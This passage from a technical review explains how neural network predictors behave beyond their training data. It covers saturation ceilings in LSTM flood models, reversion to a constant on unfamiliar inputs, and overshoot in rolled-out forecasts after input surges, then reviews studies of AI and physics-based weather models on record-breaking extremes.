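Putting extra weight on the largest error in the loss raised the ceiling above 100 mm. But the prediction for the 304 mm storm rose only from 60 to 63 mm, and the median score on ordinary data fell to 0.75. A newer kind of LSTM, with exponential functions in two of its gates, did worse than the original and predicted 52 mm for the same storm. Replacing the final tanh with an unbounded function made training unstable.

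Baste and colleagues suspect that the low ceiling comes from how the networks learn. Flows above 73 mm make up only about 0.01% of the training data, and fitting them might worsen predictions for ordinary days. Their experiments could not separate this explanation from others, such as noisy measurements of extreme floods.

### A test of a released flood model

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests hydrological models without access to their weights. It consists of 37 probes, small experiments with pass-or-fail rules based on physical laws. Each probe generates artificial weather when it runs, so no model can have memorized the case. Many probes run a case twice with one change and compare the results.

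The extreme-rain probe multiplies the largest storm in a weather record by up to ten. A model passes only if more rain never reduces runoff, the added runoff never exceeds the added rain, and at least 10% of the added rain runs off.

Li and colleagues check each probe on models whose behaviour they already know. One is a simple bucket model that conserves water exactly, and another is the same model with its daily runoff capped at 25 mm. Across ten weather records, 56% to 100% of the added rain ran off from the uncapped bucket, compared with 1% to 22% from the capped one. The capped bucket still passed on four of the ten records, so a test on one record can easily miss a ceiling. The probe therefore uses three records, and a model must pass on all three.

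They then tested a publicly released LSTM from the family of models behind Google's global flood forecasts. It outputs only river flow, so only 11 of the probes applied to it, and it passed 5. It correctly predicted more runoff when the ground was already wet, and it did not respond to rain before the rain fell. In the extreme-rain probe, however, it predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain would run off, although the simulated soil could hold no more than 320 mm. Its predicted flow also levelled off at the dry end, staying close to 0.3 mm a day during two years without rain instead of dwindling as the catchment drained.

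A ceiling would explain the extreme-rain result, but a test that examines only inputs and outputs cannot show whether the gates, the output weights or something else limited the predicted flow. The catchment was also invented, and the LSTM needed inputs that the probes do not supply. Li and colleagues filled these in using the artificial weather or training averages. They acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether a model has broken a physical law or is operating far from its training data.

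The seven AI-based models in the benchmark passed 74% of the probes that applied to them, and the 22 process-based models passed 76%, so the results don't show that neural networks are less physical than other models in general.

### Why an LSTM did well on Hurricane Harvey

*High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports an earlier, much more encouraging result. Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson trained an LSTM on rain and flow data from Brays Bayou, an urban watershed in Houston, and tested it on 2017, the year of Hurricane Harvey. Harvey's peak flow of more than 900 m³ a second was higher than any in the training data. The LSTM underestimated the peak by 15.6% and achieved a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.919 for the event.

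The process-based model in the same study, GSSHA, overestimated the peak by 82%. The comparison was weak, because the researchers had calibrated GSSHA on a single event that peaked at about 83 m³ a second and had left its infiltration module off.

The LSTM's success still needs an explanation. Its hidden values have the same limits as any other LSTM's, and the researchers trained it on a single watershed, which Kratzert and colleagues advise against. The ceiling on its output implies only that its output weights were large enough to allow a prediction of this size.

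Several differences from the Swiss study may have helped the Houston network. It used rainfall data at 15-minute intervals, so its cells had 96 steps to build up over a day of rain, while the Swiss networks had one. Its designers also rescaled the training data to run from 0 to 0.9, because this had worked better than 0 to 1 in preliminary tests. Runoff from a heavily built-up watershed may also follow rainfall more simply than runoff from an Alpine valley. The Houston study did not test whether the shorter time step or the type of watershed made a difference.

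The study provides better evidence about the choice of inputs. The successful network used 10 rain gauges, which the researchers chose because each predicted the flow well on its own. A second network used all 153 gauges in the area.

| Test data | Score with 10 gauges | Score with 153 gauges |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2017 | 0.942 | 0.666 |
| 2017 without Harvey | 0.906 | 0.864 |

The two networks had the same basic design and learned from the same flow record. They performed similarly on ordinary floods but very differently once Harvey was included. The architecture guarantees a ceiling, but how well a network predicts below it also depends on the inputs and training.

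The Harvey result comes from one storm at one gauge, and LSTMs do less well on rare floods in larger comparisons. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, report that an hourly LSTM typically misjudged the peaks of floods rarer than one in 100 years by 59.4%. Their model, which builds in hydrological equations, reduced that error by about a third, although the LSTM had a slightly better overall score. They mention saturation as an explanation from earlier work, but the two models also used different rainfall data, which could account for part of the difference.

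LSTMs can also respond too strongly. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models of 918 catchments in Central Europe on data from 1960–1990 and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. The LSTM remained the most accurate model, but it exaggerated the effect of the changed climate, mainly the effect of temperature. Its simulated mean flow fell by 8.5% to 12.6% between the two periods, while the observed flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4%. A network with a limited output can therefore still overestimate the effect of a change in its inputs.

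### Reversion to a constant

If a predictor had to return the same number for every input, the best number would depend on the loss. For training flows of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 mm a day, the mean (4) minimizes the average squared error, and the median (2) minimizes the average absolute error.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this number the optimal constant solution. For training answers y₁ to y_N and a loss L, it is the value of c that minimizes

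[L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, y_N)] / N.

Kang and colleagues propose that when a network has many input variables, its predictions tend to move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant does not depend on the input. For a network that sorts pictures into categories, it is the share of each category in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common categories.

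Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Seven contain images, including everyday photographs, faces and skin lesions, and one contains Amazon product reviews. The test inputs differed from the training inputs by, for example, adding noise to photographs or using sketches instead of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell its examples from the training examples. The small model scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the optimal constant.

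The pattern appeared with three different losses. One of them trains a network to predict both a value and its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew towards the spread of the training answers. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the outputs were merely shrinking towards zero, because the uncertainty would then have shrunk too. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Only two of the eight datasets had numerical answers, and both contained images, so the results are limited evidence about predictors of physical quantities such as river flow.

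### How the input loses its influence

The proposed mechanism has two parts. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, and the biases that remain produce roughly the optimal constant.

Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, p and q, and computes 4 + 2p + 0q. Training gave q no weight because q was always near zero for the training inputs. A familiar input with p = 3 and q = 0 gives 10. An unfamiliar input with p = 0 and q = 3 sends an equally large signal into the layer, but the prediction is only the bias, 4. In a deep network, each layer can lose part of the signal in this way.

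Kang and colleagues looked for both parts of the mechanism in networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened, and less of it lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. They also calculated that the network's output would be close to the optimal constant if the signal at a late layer were zero. A mathematical analysis of simplified ReLU networks supports this explanation, but Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when reversion will happen.

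This result and the finding that ReLU networks eventually continue in straight lines can both hold because they mostly concern different kinds of input. In the small example, an extreme input with p = 30 and q = 0 gives 64, while the unfamiliar one gives 4. A noisy photograph is unfamiliar even when its pixels are no brighter than those in the training data.

Reversion can be useful when the constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards, which were 1 for choosing the right category, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same one earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. A network that reverts to the constant will therefore tend to decline when an input is unfamiliar. For a flood predictor trained on squared error, the constant is the average flow, which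 is not a cautious forecast during a flood because it is too low.

### Ramp, ceiling or average

Normalization layers can also determine which of these failures occurs. For each input, layer normalization rescales the m values in a layer to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so their squares add up to m. If a linear output layer with bias b takes these values, its output cannot exceed b + √m · ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With 64 values, the limit is b + 8‖w‖. The scale and shift that networks often learn after normalization change the limit but do not remove it.

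Batch normalization does not make a network's output level off. When the trained network makes predictions, it rescales each value with a fixed mean and standard deviation from training, so an extreme value remains extreme.

In the table, "ramp" means that the output continues linearly, "ceiling" means that it saturates, and "average" means that it reverts to a constant. A ramp can have zero slope in some directions.

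| Network | Typical failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU layers, linear output | ramp | the last slope continues |
| The same with batch normalization | ramp | the rescaling is fixed |
| The same with layer normalization just before the output | ceiling | the normalized values have a fixed overall size |
| Sigmoid or tanh layers, linear output | ceiling | every unit has a maximum |
| LSTM, linear output | ceiling | hidden values stay between −1 and 1, and gates can block the input |
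| Any layers, sigmoid output | ceiling | the output stays between 0 and 1 before any rescaling |
| Hybrid of LSTM and HBV | ramp | the stores release water roughly in proportion to their contents |
| Deep image or text network, unfamiliar but not extreme input | often an average | the signal fades and the biases remain |

Predictions that climb too steeply are fairly easy to notice because they soon reach impossible values. A ceiling on predictions is harder to notice, but one sign is that very different storms produce nearly the same predicted peak. Weather models seem to have a similar cap near record values. For an LSTM with a linear output, anyone with the weights can also calculate the ceiling in advance and check whether it is below the alarm threshold.

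A return to the average is the hardest failure to notice because the predicted value is physically possible, has a normal order of magnitude, and is similar to what the network predicts on many days when it is working properly. When the Swiss LSTM predicts 60 mm a day for a flood of 183 mm, the forecast is far too low but still indicates a severe flood, whereas a predictor that returned to the average would forecast a normal day.

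## How a surge in the input leads to an overshooting forecast

To forecast many steps ahead, a network often uses each prediction as its next input. After a surge, such a forecast can overshoot, climbing far past any level that the real process reaches. This happens mainly because the network continues a growth trend in a straight line, feedback enlarges the error, or rescaling makes the surge look ordinary.

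### One-step forecasts and rollouts

A one-step forecast predicts the next value from observed ones. If F is the network and x₀ the latest observation, the one-step forecast is F(x₀). A rollout uses each prediction as the next input in place of a new observation, so the forecast for two steps ahead is F(F(x₀)), and so on. If the network takes a window of past values, the rollout adds each prediction to the end of the window and drops the oldest value.

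Rollouts can be any length, but *AROpt* (2026) notes that their errors build up rapidly, because even a small error can change every later prediction. Testing only one-step forecasts misses this problem, since every forecast starts from a fresh observation. Some networks avoid the feedback by predicting all the future values at once, but they can still overshoot for the other two reasons.

### Growth that never slows

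Suppose that a pond contains x kilograms of algae today and

g(x) = 1.5x − 0.005x²

kilograms tomorrow. A small amount of algae grows by almost half each day. Crowding gradually slows the growth, and the weight settles at 100 kg, because g(100) = 100. If a flood washes in more algae and the weight jumps to 120 kg, it falls back towards 100.

A ReLU network is trained on this process using only days when the pond held between 0 and 40 kg, and it fits those days almost perfectly. Beyond 40 kg, it continues in a straight line at the slope it had there, as ReLU networks generally do. At x = 40, g is 52 and its slope is 1.1, so the network's forecast beyond that point is 52 + 1.1(x − 40), or 1.1x + 8. The table shows its forecasts after a surge to 120 kg.

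| Days after the surge | Pond | One-step forecast | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 103.7 | 126.8 | 162 |
| 3 | 101.8 | 122.0 | 186.2 |

The network predicts growth when the algae in the pond are declining. Its training data contain no declines, because they cover only ponds with less than 100 kg of algae, where the algae always grow.

The one-step error is 0.005(x − 40)², so it grows quickly with the size of the surge, from 2 kg for a surge to 60 kg to 32 kg for a surge to 120 kg. A rollout can also overshoot without a surge. Starting from 40 kg, it reaches 113 kg on the fifth day, when the pond is at 91 kg.

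### When feedback makes the error grow

Over the three days in the table, the one-step error shrinks from 32 to 20 kg while the rollout's error grows from 32 to 84 kg. Let eₙ be the rollout's error after n days, and dₙ the error of a one-step forecast from the pond's true weight on day n. The network is a line with slope s in this region, so two inputs that differ by eₙ give predictions that differ by s · eₙ. Therefore

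eₙ₊₁ = s · eₙ + dₙ.

The error on the second day is 1.1 × 32 + 23.1 = 58.3, and on the third day it is 1.1 × 58.3 + 20.3 = 84.4. Each day the network enlarges the previous day's error by 10% and adds a new one.

If the one-step error were a constant d, a rollout that started without error would be off by d(sⁿ − 1)/(s − 1) after n steps, where s is the slope. This error grows without limit if s is above 1 and approaches d/(1 − s) if s is between −1 and 1. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) derives bounds of the same form for networks that simulate an oil reservoir.

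A slope below 1 at the edge of the data therefore stops the error from growing forever, but the forecast can still settle at the wrong level. Suppose the pond's training data reach 70 kg, and above that the network forecasts 0.8x + 24.5 from a current level of x. At the true resting level of 100 kg, its one-step forecast is 104.5 kg, 4.5 kg too high. But the rollout settles where 0.8x + 24.5 = x, at 122.5 kg. This is 22.5 kg too high, which equals 4.5/(1 − 0.8), or five times the one-step error.

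| Largest training input (kg) | Slope at the edge | Rollout beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 | rises faster and faster |
| 50 | 1.0 | rises by 12.5 kg a day |
| 60 | 0.9 | settles at 180 kg |
| 70 | 0.8 | settles at 122.5 kg |
| 90 | 0.6 | settles at 101.25 kg |

The version trained up to 70 kg is probably more dangerous in practice than the one trained up to 40 kg, because its error is harder to notice. After a surge to 120 kg, it forecasts 120.5, 120.9 and 121.2, as if the pond had settled at a new level.

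For networks with many inputs, the equivalent of the slope is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) finds that errors grow geometrically when this factor exceeds 1, however small the one-step error is. That is a little too strong as a general rule, because a particular forecast may not pass through inputs where the network stretches differences that much. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies time-series forecasts, gives a more careful result, an upper bound on the error, and does not claim that every such forecaster diverges.

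A slope above 1 is sometimes correct. The pond's own slope is close to 1.5 when it holds little algae, so small differences grow at first. In chaotic systems they keep growing, and *Small Models, Strong Priors* points out that no training method can remove this growth from an accurate network. The network is wrong about the pond because its slope stays at 1.1 at 120 kg, where the true slope has fallen to 0.3.

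### Rescaling each window

Many forecasting networks rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation instead of those of the whole training set. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, study the most popular version, RevIN. For a window with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the main steps are:

1. Replace each value x with (x − μ)/σ.
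2. Let the network forecast in these units.
3. Multiply the forecast by σ and add μ.

RevIN also has two adjustable numbers, which Berthelier and colleagues found made almost no difference.

With per-window rescaling, a network can apply the same daily pattern to a small household and a large factory, or keep up with electricity use that rises from year to year. Berthelier and colleagues tested a transformer on customers and dates that were not in its training data. When it forecast 24 values of electricity use from the previous 168, switching from training-set to per-window rescaling cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93. But on road traffic, the switch raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30.

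The drawback is that rescaling hides the size of a surge. The window 10, 10, 10, 10, 60 has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, using the formula in *Noise or Signal?* (2025), which divides by the number of values. (Berthelier and colleagues divide by one less, which gives 22.4.) After rescaling, the window becomes −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +2. The window 10, 10, 10, 10, 11 has a mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and it becomes the same five numbers, so the network cannot distinguish a surge of 50 from an increase of 1.

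Suppose that small increases like this one usually marked the start of steady growth in the training data, and the network has learned to output +3. For the quiet window, the forecast is 10.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 11.4, which is sensible. For the surge, it is 20 + 3 × 20 = 80, which is impossible if the sensor is measuring a pump with a maximum output of 65. If small increases had usually faded in training, the network might have output −0.5, and the forecast for the surge would have been 10. Rescaling makes the network predict whatever usually followed a rise of that shape in training, multiplied by the size of the surge, so it does not always cause an overshoot.

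Berthelier and colleagues use a signal that levels off to illustrate a related problem, in which windows that look identical after rescaling have different futures. In the pond, with windows of only two values, a rise from 10 to 14.5 kg and a rise from 80 to 88 kg both become −1, +1. The correct next value, on the same scale, is +3.76 for the first and +2.32 for the second, because crowding has slowed the growth. A network trained only on the early days would predict +3.76 both times, and so forecast 99 kg instead of 93.3 kg in the second case.

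Any check that runs after the rescaling has the same problem. A box test on the rescaled values would accept +2 if the training windows often contained +2, even though the original value, 60, might be six times the largest on record. The simple remedy is to check the original values before rescaling them.

A surge is harder to detect after rescaling when it fills more of the window. If it lifts k of the L values from a flat background to a common level, their rescaled height is √((L − k)/k), regardless of the surge's size. In a week of hourly data, a one-hour spike is rescaled to 12.9, which a check might still catch, while a day-long surge is rescaled to 2.4. *GAS-Norm* (2024) likewise notes that a single outlier strongly affects per-window rescaling, especially in short windows, but barely changes the mean and variance of a whole training set.

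The network also has time to adapt during longer anomalies. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a forecaster whose error jumped at the start and end of an anomaly but was low in the middle.

### Forecasts after real surges

Epidemics provide the most direct measurements of overshoot. *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* reports on a forecasting challenge for the US military in 2022–2023. Ensembles, which combine several models, mostly overestimated peak COVID-19 case rates among military patients, by 44% to 457%. Most predicted peaks came two to six weeks late, and the gap was wider for forecasts made four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The ensembles did better on civilian cases, where their peak forecasts ranged from 13% too low to 99% too high.

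These figures don't show that neural networks were responsible, and other evidence suggests that epidemic forecasts can easily overshoot without them. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that both people forecasting by judgement and an ensemble of models overshot the peak in British cases in July 2021. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) found that a model based on the standard equations of epidemics also overshot during surges, even though those equations include a slowdown as people become immune.

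Missing information explains some of these errors. In Poland in spring 2021, most models overshot the peak, but *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes two that predicted the turn. Their teams had anticipated new restrictions. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* reports forecasts that were too high in 6 of 12 scenarios, and they could be substantially too high if the peak had not yet formed. As in the pond, the data up to that point showed mostly growth.

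The results for neural networks are mixed. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) tested a network that incorporates epidemic equations on the 2023–2024 season. Its ten-week forecasts tended to be too low before the peak and too high after it, and they placed the peak up to four weeks late. In *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era*, by contrast, an LSTM, a similar network called a GRU and a transformer all predicted peaks that were too low. Repeating the last observed value worked best there, and it also beat neural rollouts in a glucose study described later.

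*How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) offers some support for the feedback explanation. In its simulated epidemics, errors in the estimated growth accumulated over the forecast and reduced accuracy most near turning points. Some models had competitive average errors but still missed the peak.

Time-series foundation models, large networks that can forecast series they were not trained on, also do not consistently overshoot. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, inserted outliers into a sine wave and repeated each test 30 times. The forecasts of one model, Chronos-Bolt, got steadily worse as the outliers grew, because large values dominated its internal representation of the series. An older model, Chronos, sorts values into discrete bins and handled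 outliers well on average, but it sometimes forecast an outlier. This is the closest to a direct observation of an input spike causing a false spike in the forecast, but the experiment measured squared error, which does not distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low.

Spikes can also distort a forecast without causing an overshoot. *GITCO* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models give too much weight to unusual stretches of input. Suppressing the harmful stretches reduced the error of the model TimesFM 2.5 by about 2% on average across 53 datasets, so the typical effect is small.

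The most relevant test on smooth growth, in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite of an overshoot. Three foundation models were given simple artificial series, including exponential curves. They reacted too weakly to exponential growth, and their forecasts were biased towards the historical mean. On a measure where 1 is ideal and higher values mean that the forecast moves too little, the models averaged between 1.88 and 2.20 across trends and repeating patterns. Further training on exponential series improved one model's scores on them by more than 50%, so rescaling did not make exponential growth impossible to learn.

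### Surges that fade and surges that last

A fair test of overshoot also needs surges that continue past the input, because a network that ignored every surge would never overshoot but would miss these. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, tested six networks on both kinds of surge, forecasting demand for cash from 128 past values. They added artificial surges, modelled on a real event, to the test data. Some surges affected only the input, while others began near its end and continued into the forecast period.

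Surges confined to the input raised the average absolute error by 0.4% to 19%, depending on the network, while surges that continued beyond it raised the error by 9% to 59%. This suggests that failing to follow a surge is a bigger problem than overreacting to one, but only weakly, because absolute errors don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The larger errors could be overshoots, since the surges in the second group were usually already fading when the forecast began. With typical settings, the artificial surge peaks about four steps after it starts, and in that group it started at least six steps before the forecast.

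Electricity prices are notorious for spikes. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) compares errors in spike and non-spike periods, but it defines a spike by the price that the model has to predict. A test for overshoot would instead select forecasts by whether a spike has just appeared in the input.

Selecting forecasts by their distance from a peak can create an apparent overshoot. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found that forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low, while those made within a week of it tended to be too high. Some of this pattern is unavoidable. A forecast that repeats the last value is always too high when made at a peak, because the next value is lower by definition. Even a good forecaster will look biased in such a comparison, because nobody knows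 at the time that it is the peak.

### When the real process overshoots

Some processes do go past their resting level. A faster-growing pond with g(x) = 2.8x − 0.018x² also settles at 100 kg, but from 80 kg it goes to 108.8, then 91.6, then 105.5. A forecast of 108.8 is therefore correct, and capping every forecast at 100 would make it worse.

One can separate a real overshoot from an artifact by training the same network twice, with and without the largest values, and comparing both forecasts with what happened. Trained only on 0 to 60 kg, a network for the faster pond continues past that range with a slope of 0.64 and forecasts 116 kg from an input of 80 kg. Trained on 0 to 100 kg, it forecasts 108.8 kg from the same input. The first forecast exceeds the resting level by 16 kg, of which 8.8 kg are real and 7.2 kg come from the missing data. In the original pond, extending the training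 data to 120 kg would change the forecast from a rise to 140 kg into a fall to 108 kg.

This comparison requires a record with some large surges that can be held out of training. Each forecast should start after the surge has appeared in the input, and the errors should be recorded with their signs to distinguish overshoots from undershoots. A last-value forecast from the same starting points shows how much of the error a simple method would also make. If the network does worse, replacing its fed-back predictions with observed values tests whether feedback caused the extra error, and switching from per-window to training-set rescaling tests whether the per-window rescaling did.

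## Evidence from record-breaking weather

Weather offers the largest test of prediction beyond the training data, because thousands of places break some record every year. Neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat physics-based forecasts on most standard scores, but they did worse in the first large test on record-breaking weather, mostly because their forecasts were too mild. Newer networks do much better on record heat and cold, and the way researchers scored the forecasts may explain part of the earlier failure.

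### How the record test works

Most neural networks that forecast weather learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and produce longer forecasts by rollout, feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each variable, cell and calendar month, they found the maximum and minimum ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017. Any later value above that maximum or below that minimum counts as a record. If a cell's highest March temperature in those years was 30 °C, a later March temperature of 31 °C is a heat record, even if July often reaches 35 °C. This applies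 the box test separately to each place and month. The test concerns the weather being forecast, so the forecast may start from ordinary weather.

There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Only about one in 1,100 of the tested combinations of cell and time was a heat record, so heat records hardly affect a network's average score. They are also not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

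Zhang and colleagues tested three networks: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They compared the networks with HRES, the high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes). All three networks tested predicted wind better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at nearly every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, and in different seasons and climate zones.

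### The soft cap

The networks forecast too few records, and their forecasts for record days were usually too mild. They were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks behave as if they had a "soft cap" near the most extreme training value at each place. With a hard cap at 40 °C, a forecast would be at least 1 °C too low on a day of 41 °C and at least 5 °C too low on a day of 45 °C. The cap would have to be soft because the networks do forecast some records. It would also have to be local, unlike the fixed ceiling of a flood model, because the networks can output temperatures that would be records in Norway but are ordinary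 in Spain.

### An error that grows without a cap

Another explanation for the linear growth is that training on squared error pushes each network's single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfect forecast of this average will be too low on days selected because they turned out extremely hot, and that the error will grow with the margin.

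Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an unpredictable part, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. The best forecast on average is the predictable part. On days that are x degrees above normal, this forecast averages 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 times x. It is therefore, on average, 2 °C too low on days that reach 10 °C above normal, 3 °C too low at 15 °C and 4 °C too low at 20 °C. The error grows linearly even though the forecast has no upper limit, because the unpredictable part is usually also high on the hottest days.

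Selecting days this way also creates the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasters are judged only on events that turned out extreme, they can improve their scores by exaggerating. The table compares three forecasts in the example. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecast | Typical error on all days | Average error on days at +15 °C | Typical error on days at +15 °C |
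|---|---|---|---|
| Best average forecast | 2.0 | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| One realistic simulation | 2.8 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Best average forecast, multiplied by 1.25 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The exaggerated forecast is worse than the best average forecast overall, but much better on the hottest days.

HRES resembles the second row because it simulates one possible course of the weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, that comparing it with networks that estimate an average is not like-for-like. The objection is fair, but it does not explain why HRES did better. In the example, the realistic simulation and the average forecast are too low by the same amount on the hottest days, and the simulation's typical error is larger. In general, if both forecasts use the same information equally well, the simulation has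 the larger squared error because it adds random variation of its own. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days. It may have predicted them better, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or exaggerated extremes, or benefited from the data used for scoring.

Smoothing is also a poor explanation for HRES's advantage being largest at short lead times. Forecasts of the average become smoother at longer lead times, as the possible outcomes spread out, so smoothing should have made the advantage grow with lead time.

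Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma in several ways. HRES predicted about as many records as occurred, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times, so it did not exaggerate much overall. They also compared the models on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, instead of cases in which a record occurred. HRES was again more accurate, though on far fewer cases.

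Zhang and colleagues also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. They shifted every forecast up or down by a multiple of its usual variation, which could correct for a network that was consistently too mild. HRES still had higher precision at the same recall. This is their best evidence that the networks' problem was more than smoothing. But Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that single-forecast networks often contained more information about extremes than HRES after the same statistical recalibration of each forecast.

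### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the average temperature of a grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5, but scored HRES against the analysis from which its own forecasts start. HRES has a grid resolution of 0.1°, and ERA5 has one of 0.25°.

To check whether this mattered, they scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis. HRES again performed best. However, they still took the old records from ERA5, and the HRES analysis exceeded those far more often than ERA5 did, with 338,235 wind records in 2020 instead of 53,345. Many of these probably come from differences between the datasets, such as resolution, and not from unprecedented wind.

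The operational GraphCast also had extra training on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. Its errors on that year's record-breaking weather therefore can't be purely a failure to extrapolate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-forecast models for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data can reverse the ranking. This weakens the claim that physics-based models forecast records better, but it has less effect on the finding that the networks' forecasts were too mild. Weather stations would provide a more independent reference, but Zhang and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

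### Newer models on the records of 2022

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, said the three networks belong to an "older generation". Many newer networks are probabilistic, meaning they produce an ensemble of possible forecasts. The share of those forecasts that break a record is the predicted probability of a record. In *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang's team said it was testing such models and suspected they had similar limits.

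Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise, at least for temperature. Wessel and colleagues compared two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not). The score includes days without records, so it penalizes false alarms and avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

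| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | baseline |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the networks did, but partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 times for the uncorrected ensemble. The uncorrected physics-based forecast, unlike WeatherNext 2, therefore underestimated how often records would occur. Wessel and colleagues report that weather station observations confirm their results.

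Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four neural ensembles on forecasts of record heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead. They measured the margin by which each record was broken relative to the year-to-year variation in the local monthly extreme, and compared forecasts at increasingly large margins. The networks beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, partly because the ECMWF ensemble predicted very large heat records too often when scored against ERA5. A cap on the networks' forecasts would be expected to shrink that advantage. For wind, the networks' advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

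Some of the improvements in score came mainly from days without a record, so a better score does not always mean a better forecast of the record itself. Both studies also cover a single year, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used a 1.5° grid (about 170 km at the equator), which smooths out local peaks.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a record lies outside the training range. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the public 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the records in the Wessel study may therefore have been within the network's training range. The Van Velthoven study avoids this problem by using a baseline of 1979–2021.

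In a November 2026 review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues still favour physics-based models for forecasting records. They selected 73 peer-reviewed studies, excluding preprints, and only a handful of these explicitly examine records. Almost all the evaluations of records they found used networks that produce a single forecast, so the review provides little evidence about the newer ensembles.

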